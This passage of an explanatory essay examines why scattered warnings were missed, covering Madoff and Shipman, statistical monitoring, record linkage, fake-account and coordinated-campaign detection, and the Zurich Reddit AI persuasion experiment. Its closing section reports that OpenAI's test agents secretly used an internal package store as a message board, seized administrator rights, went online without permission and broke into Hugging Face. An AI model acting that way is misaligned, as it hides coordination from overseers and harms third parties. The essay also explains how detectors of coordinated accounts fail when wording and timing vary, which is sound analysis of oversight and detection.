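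Madoff said he bought shares in large companies along with options, contracts that limited both his gains and his losses. Traders considered this an ordinary strategy. Markopolos's 2005 memorandum, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, listed about 30 red flags, including average returns of 12% a year with only seven losing months in fourteen and a half years. Markopolos offered two possible explanations, front-running and a Ponzi scheme. Front-running means using knowledge of a customer's large order to trade first and profit when the order moves the price. Markopolos thought this unlikely, and a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

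Simona Suh, the enforcement lawyer who received the memorandum, told the SEC Office of Inspector General (2009) that most of its thirty red flags amounted to saying that the returns were too good to be true. She was largely right. Steady profits, few losing months and perfect timing all describe the same account statements, so they were not independent evidence, and front-running might have explained them too. The options were better evidence. The options exchanges did not have enough volume for the trades Madoff reported, a problem already raised in the emails from 2004, and he could hardly have found private partners for them. Front-running requires real trades, so it could not explain trades that were too big for the market.

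### Looking for a different offense

In response to the third and fourth complaints, SEC staff in Washington examined Madoff's firm in 2004 and staff in New York examined it in 2005. Both teams looked mainly for front-running. The SEC Office of Inspector General's follow-up audit, *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), reports that the hedge fund manager had not explicitly mentioned front-running, but a separate tip in December 2003 had. One supervisor said they chose that focus because "that was the area of expertise for my crew," according to *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

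For a time, two offices were examining Madoff without knowing about each other's examinations. One team found out from Madoff, who told the examiners that he had already given their colleagues the information they wanted.

When the memorandum reached Suh in November 2005, the SEC's staff were already treating these examinations as evidence in Madoff's favor. Peter Lamore, one of the New York examiners, wrote in an email, *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (2005), that the memorandum made "basically the same allegations we have heard before". He thought his team's knowledge of the firm refuted most of them. Suh testified that the visits by several teams had made a Ponzi scheme seem less likely.

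But the examiners had not looked for a Ponzi scheme. A Ponzi operator would easily pass a test for front-running, because someone who makes no trades can't trade ahead of his customers. If anything, the result should have increased suspicion. Markopolos had offered two explanations for the returns, and the examiners had eliminated one, for reasons Suh found convincing. That left a Ponzi scheme or an honest trader with astonishing timing. Madoff was also citing the examinations to reassure hesitant investors.

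Suh did not remember seeing the hedge fund manager's complaint, and agreed in 2009 that knowing about it would have helped. When she asked about the 2004 emails, colleagues told her that the person who wrote them had backed away from them and called them rumors.

Combining the complaints would have strengthened the case for a serious investigation, but a single outside check could have exposed Madoff even if they had stayed separate. The Depository Trust Company's records of who holds American securities would have shown that he did not have the shares on his clients' statements. The Washington team drafted a letter asking another organization for trading data but never sent it, because the team thought reviewing the data would take too long. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Kotz points out that there would have been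 very little to review, since Madoff was not making the trades. In the New York examination, a financial institution that supposedly cleared Madoff's trades replied that his account had shown no activity in the period. The official who received the reply did not follow it up, and the examiners said they never saw it.

### A form for each death

The evidence against Shipman was spread across separate entries in the public records of deaths. A doctor who had been treating a patient could certify the cause of death. Before a cremation, that doctor also completed a Form B describing the circumstances, a doctor from elsewhere signed a Form C, and a medical referee at the crematorium reviewed the papers. Each of them assessed one death at a time. According to the Shipman Inquiry's *Second Report* (2003), the referee would have assured the police that Shipman always completed his forms satisfactorily.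 The Health Foundation, a British charity, notes in its summary of the Inquiry's work that the bodies responsible for family doctors also had no monitoring that might have detected him.

The people who became suspicious were those who dealt with many of the deaths. Deborah Bambroffe, a funeral director, noticed that Shipman's patients were often elderly women who had died at home, alone and fully dressed, with no sign that they had been ill. Doctors at the Brooke Practice, across the road from Shipman, signed many of his Form Cs. On March 24, 1998, one of them, Linda Reynolds, took their concerns to the coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths. Shipman had signed 16 cremation forms in three months, while the Brooke Practice, with about three times as many patients, had had 14 deaths in total.

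The coroner passed this on to the police and said that Shipman might be a caring doctor who looked after dying patients at home, or he might be killing them.

### Why the police closed the case

Detective Inspector David Smith began by interviewing Reynolds, but did not ask how she had arrived at the death rates and never understood why they mattered. She told him that if Shipman was murdering patients, he was probably using a drug, and that two bodies were still at the undertakers'. Smith did not seek an autopsy on either. The Inquiry later concluded that Shipman had killed both women and that tests would have found morphine.

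Smith then asked the register office for copies of every death certificate that Shipman had signed in six months. Shipman had signed 31, but the office probably gave Smith only 19 or 20. Smith took his list to the health authority, where its medical adviser, Alan Banks, examined 14 sets of patients' records. Banks knew and respected Shipman. He looked for the features that had worried Reynolds and, because some of the deaths lacked some of them, concluded that there was no pattern.

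That was a mistake, because a pattern can be strong evidence without appearing in every case. Thirteen of the 14 patients were women. If men and women were equally likely to die, at least 13 of 14 would be women only about once in 1,100 times. For ten of the patients, Banks noted that Shipman was there when they died or close to that time, but he did not mention this to Smith. When something struck Banks as odd, he immediately found an innocent explanation. He told Smith that he would have referred a few of the deaths to the coroner, but suggested that the computer records might be incomplete.

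Smith found this reassuring. He did not check the national police computer, which would have shown that Shipman had convictions from the 1970s for drug offenses involving dishonesty. The Inquiry thought Smith had probably assumed a man like Shipman would have no criminal record. On April 16 Smith told Reynolds that he had found nothing to confirm her suspicions, and mentioned the lack of a motive. The investigation closed the next day. Shipman killed three more patients before his arrest that September.

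The Inquiry eventually concluded that Shipman had killed 215 people. According to its *Sixth Report*, it examined 888 cases and found compelling evidence in 394 that he was not responsible. In another 45, it had a real suspicion but could not decide. Many individual deaths remained ambiguous even after his guilt was established.

### Keeping a running total

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) examined whether Shipman could have been detected from the number of deaths alone. They applied a statistical test to the deaths of his patients aged 65 and over. Abraham Wald had developed the test during the Second World War, partly so that inspectors of military supplies could stop testing as soon as they had enough evidence. Like Turing's decibans, it accumulates evidence by adding logarithms.

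The monitor first chooses two explanations to compare, such as a normal death rate and a doubled one. It then estimates how many deaths to expect each year if the rate is normal. This estimate has to allow for the patients' health, since, as the statistician Woodall notes of heart surgery, patients of very different ages and conditions do not have the same chance of survival. After each year, the monitor updates a running total:

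new total = old total + (0.69 × deaths observed) − deaths expected

The total is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a doubled death rate over a normal one. Each death is twice as probable under the doubled rate, so it doubles the ratio and adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, to the total. The total falls by 1 for each death expected at the normal rate, because the doubled rate predicts one more.

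Finally, the monitor sets two thresholds. If it accepts about a 1% chance of each kind of error, it raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 99 to 1, which is a total of +4.6. At −4.6 it concludes that the rate has not doubled. For a doctor who should have ten deaths a year, the test would work like this:

| Deaths each year | Change in the total each year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.07 | Cleared in the 2nd year |
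| 14 | −0.30 | Cleared in the 16th year |
| 16 | +1.09 | Alarm in the 5th year |
| 20 | +3.86 | Alarm in the 2nd year |

With 16 deaths a year, each year's evidence favors a doubled rate by only about 3 to 1, but five years together favor it by more than 200 to 1. A monitor that restarted from zero every January would never raise an alarm about this doctor. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied the same test to hospitals and shows results from a version that restarted each year. Restarting can help because a long good record can otherwise hide a recent change for the worse.

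The second row of the table is more worrying. A doctor who murdered four patients a year, on top of ten natural deaths, would eventually pass the test. Fourteen deaths are closer to the normal ten than to the doubled twenty, so they count as evidence against doubling. The monitor would have to test for a smaller increase to catch this doctor.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that, with thresholds they considered reasonable, the test could have raised an alarm about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors they compared him with. An alarm in 1985 might have saved most of his victims, while one in 1997 would have come only months before Reynolds went to the coroner.

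Reynolds's figures show how much the choice of comparison matters. A practice a third the size of hers should have had about 4.7 deaths in three months. Shipman's 16 would have raised the total to +6.4, a ratio of about 600 to 1, and set off the alarm immediately. But if his patients had been old enough to die at twice the rate of hers, he should have had 9.3 deaths, and the ratio would have been only about 6 to 1. Reynolds's colleagues had also made the comparison because they were already worried, which makes it weaker evidence than the same result from a routine check. On the other hand, her count of 16 left out burials, most hospital deaths and any cremation for which another practice had signed the form.

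### How many innocent doctors?

A test that can catch Shipman must also avoid flagging innocent doctors. Suppose a country has 30,000 family doctors and one is a murderer. If the test has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each innocent doctor, it will flag about 300 of them. The monitor could reduce that chance to one in a million by raising the alarm threshold to +13.8. It would then probably flag no innocent doctors, but the doctor with 16 deaths a year would not set off an alarm until the 13th year.

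Raising the threshold does not prevent false alarms about doctors whose patients die more often for innocent reasons. The test compares a doubled death rate with a normal one, and a doctor who looks after several nursing homes may have a doubled rate. More data would only make the alarm more certain. In *The Art of Statistics* (2019), Spiegelhalter describes a pilot scheme for monitoring family doctors that promptly identified one with a higher death rate than Shipman's. That doctor worked in a seaside town with many retirement homes and helped his patients avoid dying in hospital. The coroner had given the police the same explanation for Shipman's death rate.

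Courts have wrongly convicted nurses over clusters of deaths, so how a monitor responds to an alarm matters a great deal. Confidentially reviewing the records of many innocent doctors would be tolerable if it caught a murderer, but publicly accusing them would not. The review also needs a different kind of evidence from the data that raised the alarm, because toxicology could distinguish Shipman from the doctor by the sea, while another year of death counts might not.

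The test also looks better in hindsight, because Spiegelhalter and colleagues already knew which doctor was guilty. The same is true of *Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, which plotted Shipman's patients' deaths on control charts, a simpler way of separating ordinary variation from variation with a special cause. A health authority in 1985 would have had to choose the age group, the comparison and the threshold without knowing what it was looking for.

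### Disbelief and its rivals

Banks is the clearest example of disbelief in either case. He had the records and, the Inquiry found, must have known that the underlying concern was that Shipman was killing patients. The idea seemed so incredible to him that the Inquiry doubted he had considered it a real possibility. His disbelief came largely from respect for Shipman, so it can't be separated from deference. Smith had also not told him about the difference in death rates. The Inquiry thought there was a real possibility that knowing about it would have made Banks less certain.

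The Inquiry nevertheless put most of the blame on Smith and on his superior, Chief Superintendent David Sykes, who gave an unusual case to a detective experienced only in routine investigations and barely supervised him. Smith admitted that he had not known how to proceed. The Inquiry believed that a competent senior detective would probably have obtained an autopsy. An autopsy would have made Banks's opinion much less important.

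In the SEC's case, Kotz told the senators that many people "just simply didn't believe" Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme. He also blamed narrow examinations, pressure to complete a certain number each year, and a failure to consider the complaints together. Suh's testimony suggests that not all the staff dismissed the allegation. One of her supervisors thought it was so enormous that they had to look into it, and Suh considered it very serious. But she had never worked on a Ponzi case, and Madoff did not fit her idea of someone who would run one. She relied on Lamore as the industry expert, though nearly everything in his examination report came from Madoff. By the summer of 2006, her supervisors' goal was to make Madoff register as an investment adviser.

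Lack of expertise had also been a problem in 2000, when Markopolos presented his analysis at the SEC's Boston office and a senior official did not understand it. Kotz's report, in a passage quoted by Talking Points Memo, calls this the likely reason the office did not pursue the complaint. Someone who already thinks a fraud is unlikely has no reason to change their mind because of an analysis they cannot follow.

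Workload explains some of the delays. The SEC receives hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, and presumably few of them concern a fraud like Madoff's. Its examinations of Madoff began six months or more after the complaints. But two teams carried out nearly identical examinations, so a shared list of open cases would have saved work. Better record sharing would also have given Suh the hedge fund manager's complaint. It could not have solved the whole problem, because the 2005 memorandum had already put most of the evidence in one document.

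Some private firms saw the same red flags and decided not to invest with Madoff, even though they could not demand his records. The warning signs were therefore clear enough to act on, but investors could act on less evidence than the SEC. They lose little by putting their money elsewhere if a suspicion turns out to be wrong, whereas a regulator's false accusation may destroy an honest firm.

The SEC could have asked an outside organization to confirm some of Madoff's trades without harming anyone or believing the allegation. The follow-up audit recommended that the SEC make such checks mandatory. Under that rule, an examiner who was sure Madoff was honest would still have had to request confirmation.

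## How do algorithms find one operator behind many accounts?

The offices that dealt with Madoff and Shipman rarely compared one report with another, because that was nobody's job. Some statistical methods are designed solely to make such comparisons, estimating how likely it is that the same person or object produced two records, two radar echoes or two online accounts. Each method needs an assumption about how common such links are, or about what someone trying to hide them could do. That assumption acts as a prior, even if the method's designers never wrote it down.

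### Matching records

Record linkage matches entries for the same person. Howard Newcombe gave it a basis in probability in 1959, and Fellegi and Sunter turned the idea into a general rule in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). The rule compares two records field by field and classifies them as belonging to one person, belonging to two people, or needing review by a clerk because the evidence is too weak.

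Suppose two clinics in the same town have 1,000 patients each, and 500 people are patients at both. When two records belong to the same person, the surnames agree 90% of the time and differ the rest of the time because of misspellings. When the records belong to different people, the surnames agree 1% of the time. Agreement favors a match by 90 to 1, or 19.5 decibans on Turing's logarithmic scale. Fellegi and Sunter call this logarithm a weight, and each field has one weight for agreement and another for disagreement.

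| Field | Agrees if one person | Agrees if two people | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 90% | 1% | +19.5 | −10.0 |
| Birth year | 95% | 2% | +16.8 | −12.9 |
| First initial | 90% | 10% | +9.5 | −9.5 |

The clinics add up the weights for each pair of records. A pair that agrees on everything scores about 46, and a pair with the same surname and birth year but different initials scores about 27. Suppose the clinics link every pair above 40, reject every pair below 20 and send the rest to a clerk.

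Comparing every patient at one clinic with every patient at the other makes a million pairs. About 385 of the 500 shared patients agree on all three fields, and so do about 20 pairs of different people, by coincidence. The clinics therefore make 405 links, and 95% of them are correct. The clerk gets 223 pairs and finds 43 more shared patients. The other 72 are among the rejected pairs.

If the clinics were in distant cities and shared only 5 patients, the weights would stay the same. About 20 pairs of strangers would still agree on everything, but only about 4 genuine pairs would, so five links in six would be wrong. Two records that score 46 are almost certainly the same person in the first case but probably not in the second, because the share of true matches among all pairs falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000.

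Fellegi and Sunter's rule does not use that share. LIMSWiki's *Record linkage* explains that the user sets limits on the rates of false and missed matches, and the rule sends as few pairs as possible to the clerks. But the rate of false matches is 20 in a million in both examples, so a user who checked only that figure would not notice that most of the links between the distant clinics were wrong. To work out how likely a link is to be correct, the user has to apply Bayes' rule with the prior.

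The weights can also reflect how common a name is. Winkler, in *Frequency-Based Matching in the Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, points out that a rare surname distinguishes people better than a common one. If only one person in 10,000 has the name, agreement on it counts for 39.5 instead of 19.5. However, adding weights assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently. Resnick (2017), in *The Estimation of Match Validity under the Fellegi-Sunter Paradigm*, notes that two strangers with the same first name are more likely than other strangers to share a surname, because both names vary with ethnicity. Adding the weights counts part of that evidence twice, and the resulting false matches mostly affect communities that use few names.

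Computer matching has done well in practice. Slides from the *Record Linkage* course by Eustat, the Basque statistics office, describe a matching project that relied entirely on clerks. It took 3,000 people six months and had a false match rate of 5%. In a later project, in 1990, a computer matched 75% of the records and 200 clerks handled the rest in six weeks, with a false match rate of 0.2%. But unlike most people in such files, a hidden actor is often trying to avoid a match.

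### Radar echoes

A radar tracker has a similar problem but less information. Every few seconds it receives a set of unlabeled echoes, each of which may come from an aircraft it is already following, a new aircraft, or clutter such as birds, waves and electronic noise. Donald Reid's multiple hypothesis tracking, published in 1979, keeps several combinations of these explanations and recalculates their probabilities as more echoes arrive. *Forty Years of Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (2019) reviews its later use in surveillance and other fields.

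To calculate the probabilities, Reid's method requires advance estimates of how many new aircraft and how much clutter to expect in a given area. Suppose clutter is a hundred times as common as new aircraft. The odds that a single unexplained echo is an aircraft are then 1 to 100. But an aircraft keeps moving along a plausible path. If each later echo on that path is 50 times as probable with an aircraft there as without one, the odds of an aircraft rise to 1 to 2 after the second echo and 25 to 1 after the third.

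If the engineers set the expected number of new aircraft to zero, the tracker must treat every echo that does not fit a known aircraft as clutter, even if those echoes form a straight line. It would still follow known aircraft well, so routine tests might never expose the error.

A tracker can lose the new aircraft even with a sensible prior. The number of combinations grows quickly, so a working system has to discard the unlikely ones to stay within its computing power. If it drops everything below 1% after each sweep, it will repeat the railway clerk's mistake by dropping this aircraft at the first echo, when its probability is just under 1%, and starting again at the next.

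### One machine with many names

People online sometimes invent extra identities, which patients and aircraft do not usually do. A Sybil is one of many false identities run by a single operator. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) asked whether a computer network could rule them out. He was concerned with systems that store copies of a file on several strangers' machines in case some machines fail or their owners cheat. If a single machine is posing as all of them, the copies provide no protection.

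Douceur proved that a participant in a network cannot be sure that two unfamiliar identities belong to different machines, unless a central authority vouches for them or some unrealistic assumptions hold. His proof holds even in a network where every message arrives and nobody can forge anyone else's identity.

Two identities can directly show that they are distinct only by doing something together that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so a machine 50 times as powerful can pass as 50 participants. The tests must also happen all at once, because otherwise a single machine can take them one after another under any number of names.

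Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not stop one operator from running many accounts. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an operator with enough power to pass as ten members can use those ten to admit any number of others. If 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest machine can get 100 identities accepted by presenting a different one to each group of ten.

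Every defense Douceur considered that does not rely on an authority depends on a limit to the attacker's resources. Designers who make new members solve a puzzle to join a network are assuming that nobody has much more computing power than anybody else. This is a judgment about capability, like the German navy's about Enigma, but it is stored in a program's settings, where nobody is likely to reconsider it. Reliance on an authority can be just as easy to overlook. Douceur noted that one storage system identified machines partly by their internet addresses, which a central body allocates, and that a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would weaken the system's protection even if nobody changed the system itself.

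### Trust from known accounts

Douceur's proof concerns certainty, but a company running a social network can work with a list of accounts that are probably fake. It also has evidence that Douceur's hypothetical network lacked, which is the record of who is friends with whom. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) describes SybilRank, a system that uses these friendships.

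SybilRank starts with some accounts that staff have verified as genuine and gives each an equal amount of "trust". In every round, each account divides its trust equally among its friends. Genuine users have many friendships with one another, while fakes are supposed to have few with genuine users, so trust spreads quickly among the genuine accounts and reaches the fakes slowly. SybilRank stops after a small number of rounds, divides each account's trust by its number of friends, and puts the accounts with the lowest results at the bottom of a list for staff to inspect.

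The algorithm must stop early, before trust evens out between genuine and fake accounts. In a small example with five genuine accounts and four fakes, Cao and colleagues place 648 units of trust on two of the genuine ones. After four rounds, the genuine accounts have between 30 and 48 units per friend and the fakes have between 5 and 18. After more than fifty rounds, every account has 27 units per friend.

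Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million users. Tuenti had 14 employees looking for fakes, mostly by following up users' complaints, and only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. Staff then inspected the 2,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest, and all of them were fake. Random samples suggested that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. Higher in the ranking, the share dropped sharply, to about 50% and then 10%. The researchers estimated that staff could check the lowest 200,000 in 570 hours, and would need about 10,300 hours to find as many fakes from complaints.

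Those percentages measure how often SybilRank was right about the accounts it ranked lowest, not how many fakes it missed, a figure Tuenti kept confidential. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that fakes with many real users as friends can rank high.

SybilRank assumes that the starting accounts are genuine and that fakes cannot make many friends among genuine users. Its mathematical guarantee depends on the second assumption, because the number of fakes that can outrank genuine users grows with the number of friendships between the two groups. Genuine users can also be mistaken for fakes if they have just joined and so have few friends, or if their community has few ties to the starting accounts and so receives little trust. Cao and colleagues therefore left out very recent users and spread the starting accounts across many communities.

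The belief about friendships was too optimistic. In *Íntegro*, Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015) reran SybilRank on the people who used Tuenti on one day in February 2014. Only 43% of the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. Many fakes had befriended large numbers of real people, and some that SybilRank ranked well had more than 300 friends, while the average user had 254. The earlier trial had also included many dormant accounts and removed friendships from accounts with very large numbers of friends, which made the fakes easier to separate.

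Íntegro, the rival system from the same paper, assumes that fakes will befriend real users. It tries to predict which users will accept them and gives those users' friendships less weight, so less trust reaches the fakes. An operator can change how a fake behaves but can't control the habits of the people it befriends. The predictions were only moderately accurate, yet 95% of Íntegro's lowest-ranked 20,000 accounts were fake. Íntegro's designers ran this comparison themselves, on a single network and with samples of 100 accounts, but a gap between 43% and 95% is too large to be sampling error. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a later system, tested on Facebook, that also uses how people respond to friend requests and works on new accounts after only a few requests.

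### Accounts that behave alike

Other methods ignore friendships and look for accounts that do the same things. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a general procedure in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. The analyst first guesses what coordinated accounts would share, such as images, links or posting times. A program then connects any two accounts that share unusually many of these, discards the weaker connections, and reports the groups that remain. Sharing something popular counts for little, for the same reason that sharing a common surname does in record linkage.

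Algorithms look for repeatedly shared links because unconnected people often post the same link but seldom do so repeatedly within a short time, according to *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021). This likelihood-ratio argument depends on honest users being mostly independent, an assumption that Pacheco and colleagues state openly.

They tried the procedure on five collections of tweets. In tweets about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, it found three groups totaling 315 accounts that posted the same images, one group supporting the protests and two opposing them. In tweets from around the 2018 American elections, they searched for accounts that used identical sequences of at least five hashtags in a day, and found 1,809. In two of the three collections where the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts scored low on a test for automation,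 so a monitor examining one account at a time would probably have taken them for human.

The largest group in the election tweets, seen on a single day, had 404 accounts. They posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The procedure correctly linked all 404 accounts to one source, but that source was a public campaign. Pacheco and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish malicious coordination from benign, and recommend that a person inspect every group.

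This procedure contains an easily missed assumption about how much coordination exists. In three of the five studies, the researchers kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of the connections between accounts. Such a rule would return the most similar 1% of pairs even if nobody were coordinating, and it would discard most of the connections between coordinated accounts if the platform were full of them. Pacheco and colleagues suggest a better approach for future work, shuffling the data at random many times and keeping only the connections stronger than chance would produce.

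*Agents in the Wild* (2026) applied similar reasoning to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions with tools over many steps. It looked for identical posts, activity in the same ten-minute periods, names that differed only by a number, and agents that replied to themselves. Volunteers also used names and phrases to trace OpenAI's agents in 2026. Of 27,270 Moltbook agents, 3,734 showed at least one of these signs, but only 20 showed three or more, so the 3,734 are better described as leads than as discoveries. The most repeated text appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. Even this may not point to one operator, because the text was a command for creating a cryptocurrency token, which unconnected owners could each have copied.

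### The Zurich accounts

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. They wanted to know how persuasive the comments were. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posted more than a thousand comments under invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counselor. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that people reviewed the comments before posting them.

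Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit's automatic spam filters "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), hiding their posts from everyone else. The filters detected spam one account at a time. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone connected the 21 with one another or used them to find the other 13. Ho (2025) reports that the forum's moderators learned of the operation because the researchers told them.

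The moderators lacked evidence that could link the accounts to one another. Disbelief is a poor explanation for this failure, since the forum already had a rule against undisclosed AI comments and its moderators knew that such accounts were possible. The researchers were not promoting a product or a website, so the accounts shared no URL, and each comment answered a different person's post. The thirteen accounts would have had to resemble one another strongly to stand out on a forum with 3.8 million members.

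The experiment does not show how well Reddit's filters work in general. Nobody has published how many genuine users the filters hid over the same months, and new accounts that comment often may trigger a spam filter no matter who writes the comments.

### Campaigns that do not repeat themselves

People supervised the Zurich accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of "swarms", groups of AI-run accounts that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal, adapt to responses and need little human direction. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes these from ordinary botnets and from people who use AI to run several accounts. The last category fits the Zurich experiment better. Schroeder and colleagues observe that existing detectors look for accounts too similar to be independent, and AI makes it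 easy to give every account its own voice.

Accounts in a swarm may resemble one another without anyone coordinating them. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network of 50 AI agents, 10 of which were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In some runs these ten knew only their goal. In others they also knew who their teammates were, or met regularly to discuss and vote on tactics. Knowing their teammates produced nearly as much coordination as the meetings did. A monitor that waits for evidence of orders from a central operator could therefore miss such a group. The agents were still detectable by comparing their behavior, because they shared one another's posts and their messages grew more alike.

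The best measurements of detection come from Antonakaki and Ioannidis's *TeleTwin* (2026). They collected about a million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts in Gaza and between Iran and Israel. They then added invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels to their copy of the data, so they knew which channels a detector should find. An AI model wrote the campaigns, which spread fictional claims among ordinary-looking posts.

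Each detector worked only if the operator behaved as its designers had assumed. Antonakaki and Ioannidis scored each one by the chance that it ranked a random campaign channel as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that looked for identical text scored 1 when the campaign copied its messages, and between 0.36 and 0.53 when it reworded them. The score for detecting simultaneous posting fell from at least 0.95 to about 0.5 when the timing varied, and a detector that looked for shared links was useless against campaigns that had none.

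A detector that compared the meaning of messages did much better. It scored 1 against every campaign that posted its claims often, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Quiet campaigns with vague claims were harder to detect. Although the detector still scored 0.87 against the hardest of them, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found no campaign channels. There were so few campaign channels to find that a few ordinary channels, which resembled one another even more closely, were enough to fill the top of the list.

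Antonakaki and Ioannidis also counted the false alarms. To catch 80% of the channels in that campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the ordinary ones. With 10 campaign channels among roughly 195 others, that is about 8 correct alarms and 32 false ones. It wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative views of world politics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some of these groups had only a few channels, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the cause is clear. A program that measures similarity will tend to flag channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat one another, even if they aren't coordinated.

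The detectors failed when the ordinary channels were also AI-written. In a simulated version of Telegram, the ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as the real ones, and no detector scored much above 0.6. The best detector could find 80% of the campaign channels only by flagging more than half of the 120 ordinary ones. Some of those had repeated the campaign's claims, so the people a campaign persuades may be among the first accused of belonging to it. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because a single AI model wrote every channel. But as more people write with AI, similar wording will become weaker evidence of a common operator.

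A platform could rely less on similarity by checking who is behind each account, acting as the kind of central authority Douceur had in mind. Reddit introduced such a check in 2026, but Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that the site asks for proof that an account is run by a human only when it already suspects otherwise. Checking everyone would cover the accounts that raise no suspicion, but it would take away many people's privacy on a site where they often discuss things they would not put their names to. Even then, the Zurich researchers could have passed with all 34 of their accounts, because they were human and read each comment before it appeared. Stopping them would have required a test of whether each account belonged to a different person.

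## Why did nobody see in time that OpenAI's agents were acting together?

Reddit's moderators learned about the Zurich accounts because the people who ran them admitted it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The people running those agents could not admit it, because they did not know. The agents had set up a message board inside OpenAI's own systems, where they left messages for one another without permission. Other OpenAI agents had done the same on a German wiki for much of May and June.

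Several people saw parts of this while it was happening. By June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had worked out that agents were communicating, and they let the test continue. So it is wrong to say of that date, the most important one, that nobody connected the evidence because nobody thought such a thing possible.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach. It intended most of these agents to work alone, and many to work without the internet. They could install software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network, and they began leaving each other messages there. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory on May 12 asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents found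 such notes and began leaving their own. They used a shared password that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so there was no break-in for a security tool to detect. By May 26 some agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet.

Around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission. OpenAI's published accounts leave out who was on the team, what they thought was happening and whom they told.

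On June 27 a security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code. They saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call still advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator rights over Artifactory the day before, but OpenAI did not discover this until July 5.

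Late on July 4 the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. Responders found a user account and add-on programs that nobody at OpenAI had approved. They took Artifactory offline, withdrew the agents' passwords, closed the hole that had given the agents administrator rights and reported it to the manufacturer. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7 with a rebuilt copy of Artifactory. By July 8 agents were back on the internet and had started a new message board.

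According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not realize in early July that the first message board existed, or why it mattered that agents were communicating. Yet responders had identified the board eight days before the July 5 investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) gives the impression that the company discovered the messages in early July and shut the board down, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the messages disappeared as a side effect of rebuilding Artifactory. The difference matters because the company could have deleted the messages on purpose only if it knew about them.

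### How two inquiries turned out to be one

Between July 11 and 13 the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, collected passwords for its internal services and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by correlating its security alerts, then used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the whole campaign to one autonomous system of agents.

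Unlike the railway's clerk, Hugging Face recognized that the events had a single source, but it did not know whose system was responsible. It reported the crime to the police and suggested that an attacker had either removed the safeguards from a commercial model or used a freely downloadable model that had none. Neither explanation was right, because the system belonged to a company that had lost track of its own test.

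OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test, but OpenAI says that nothing connected it with Hugging Face at that point.

A routine request revealed the connection. Responders had found Hugging Face passwords among stolen material that the agents kept in an account on an outside storage service. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled two of them while dealing with its own intruder. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls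 this his favorite detail of the affair.

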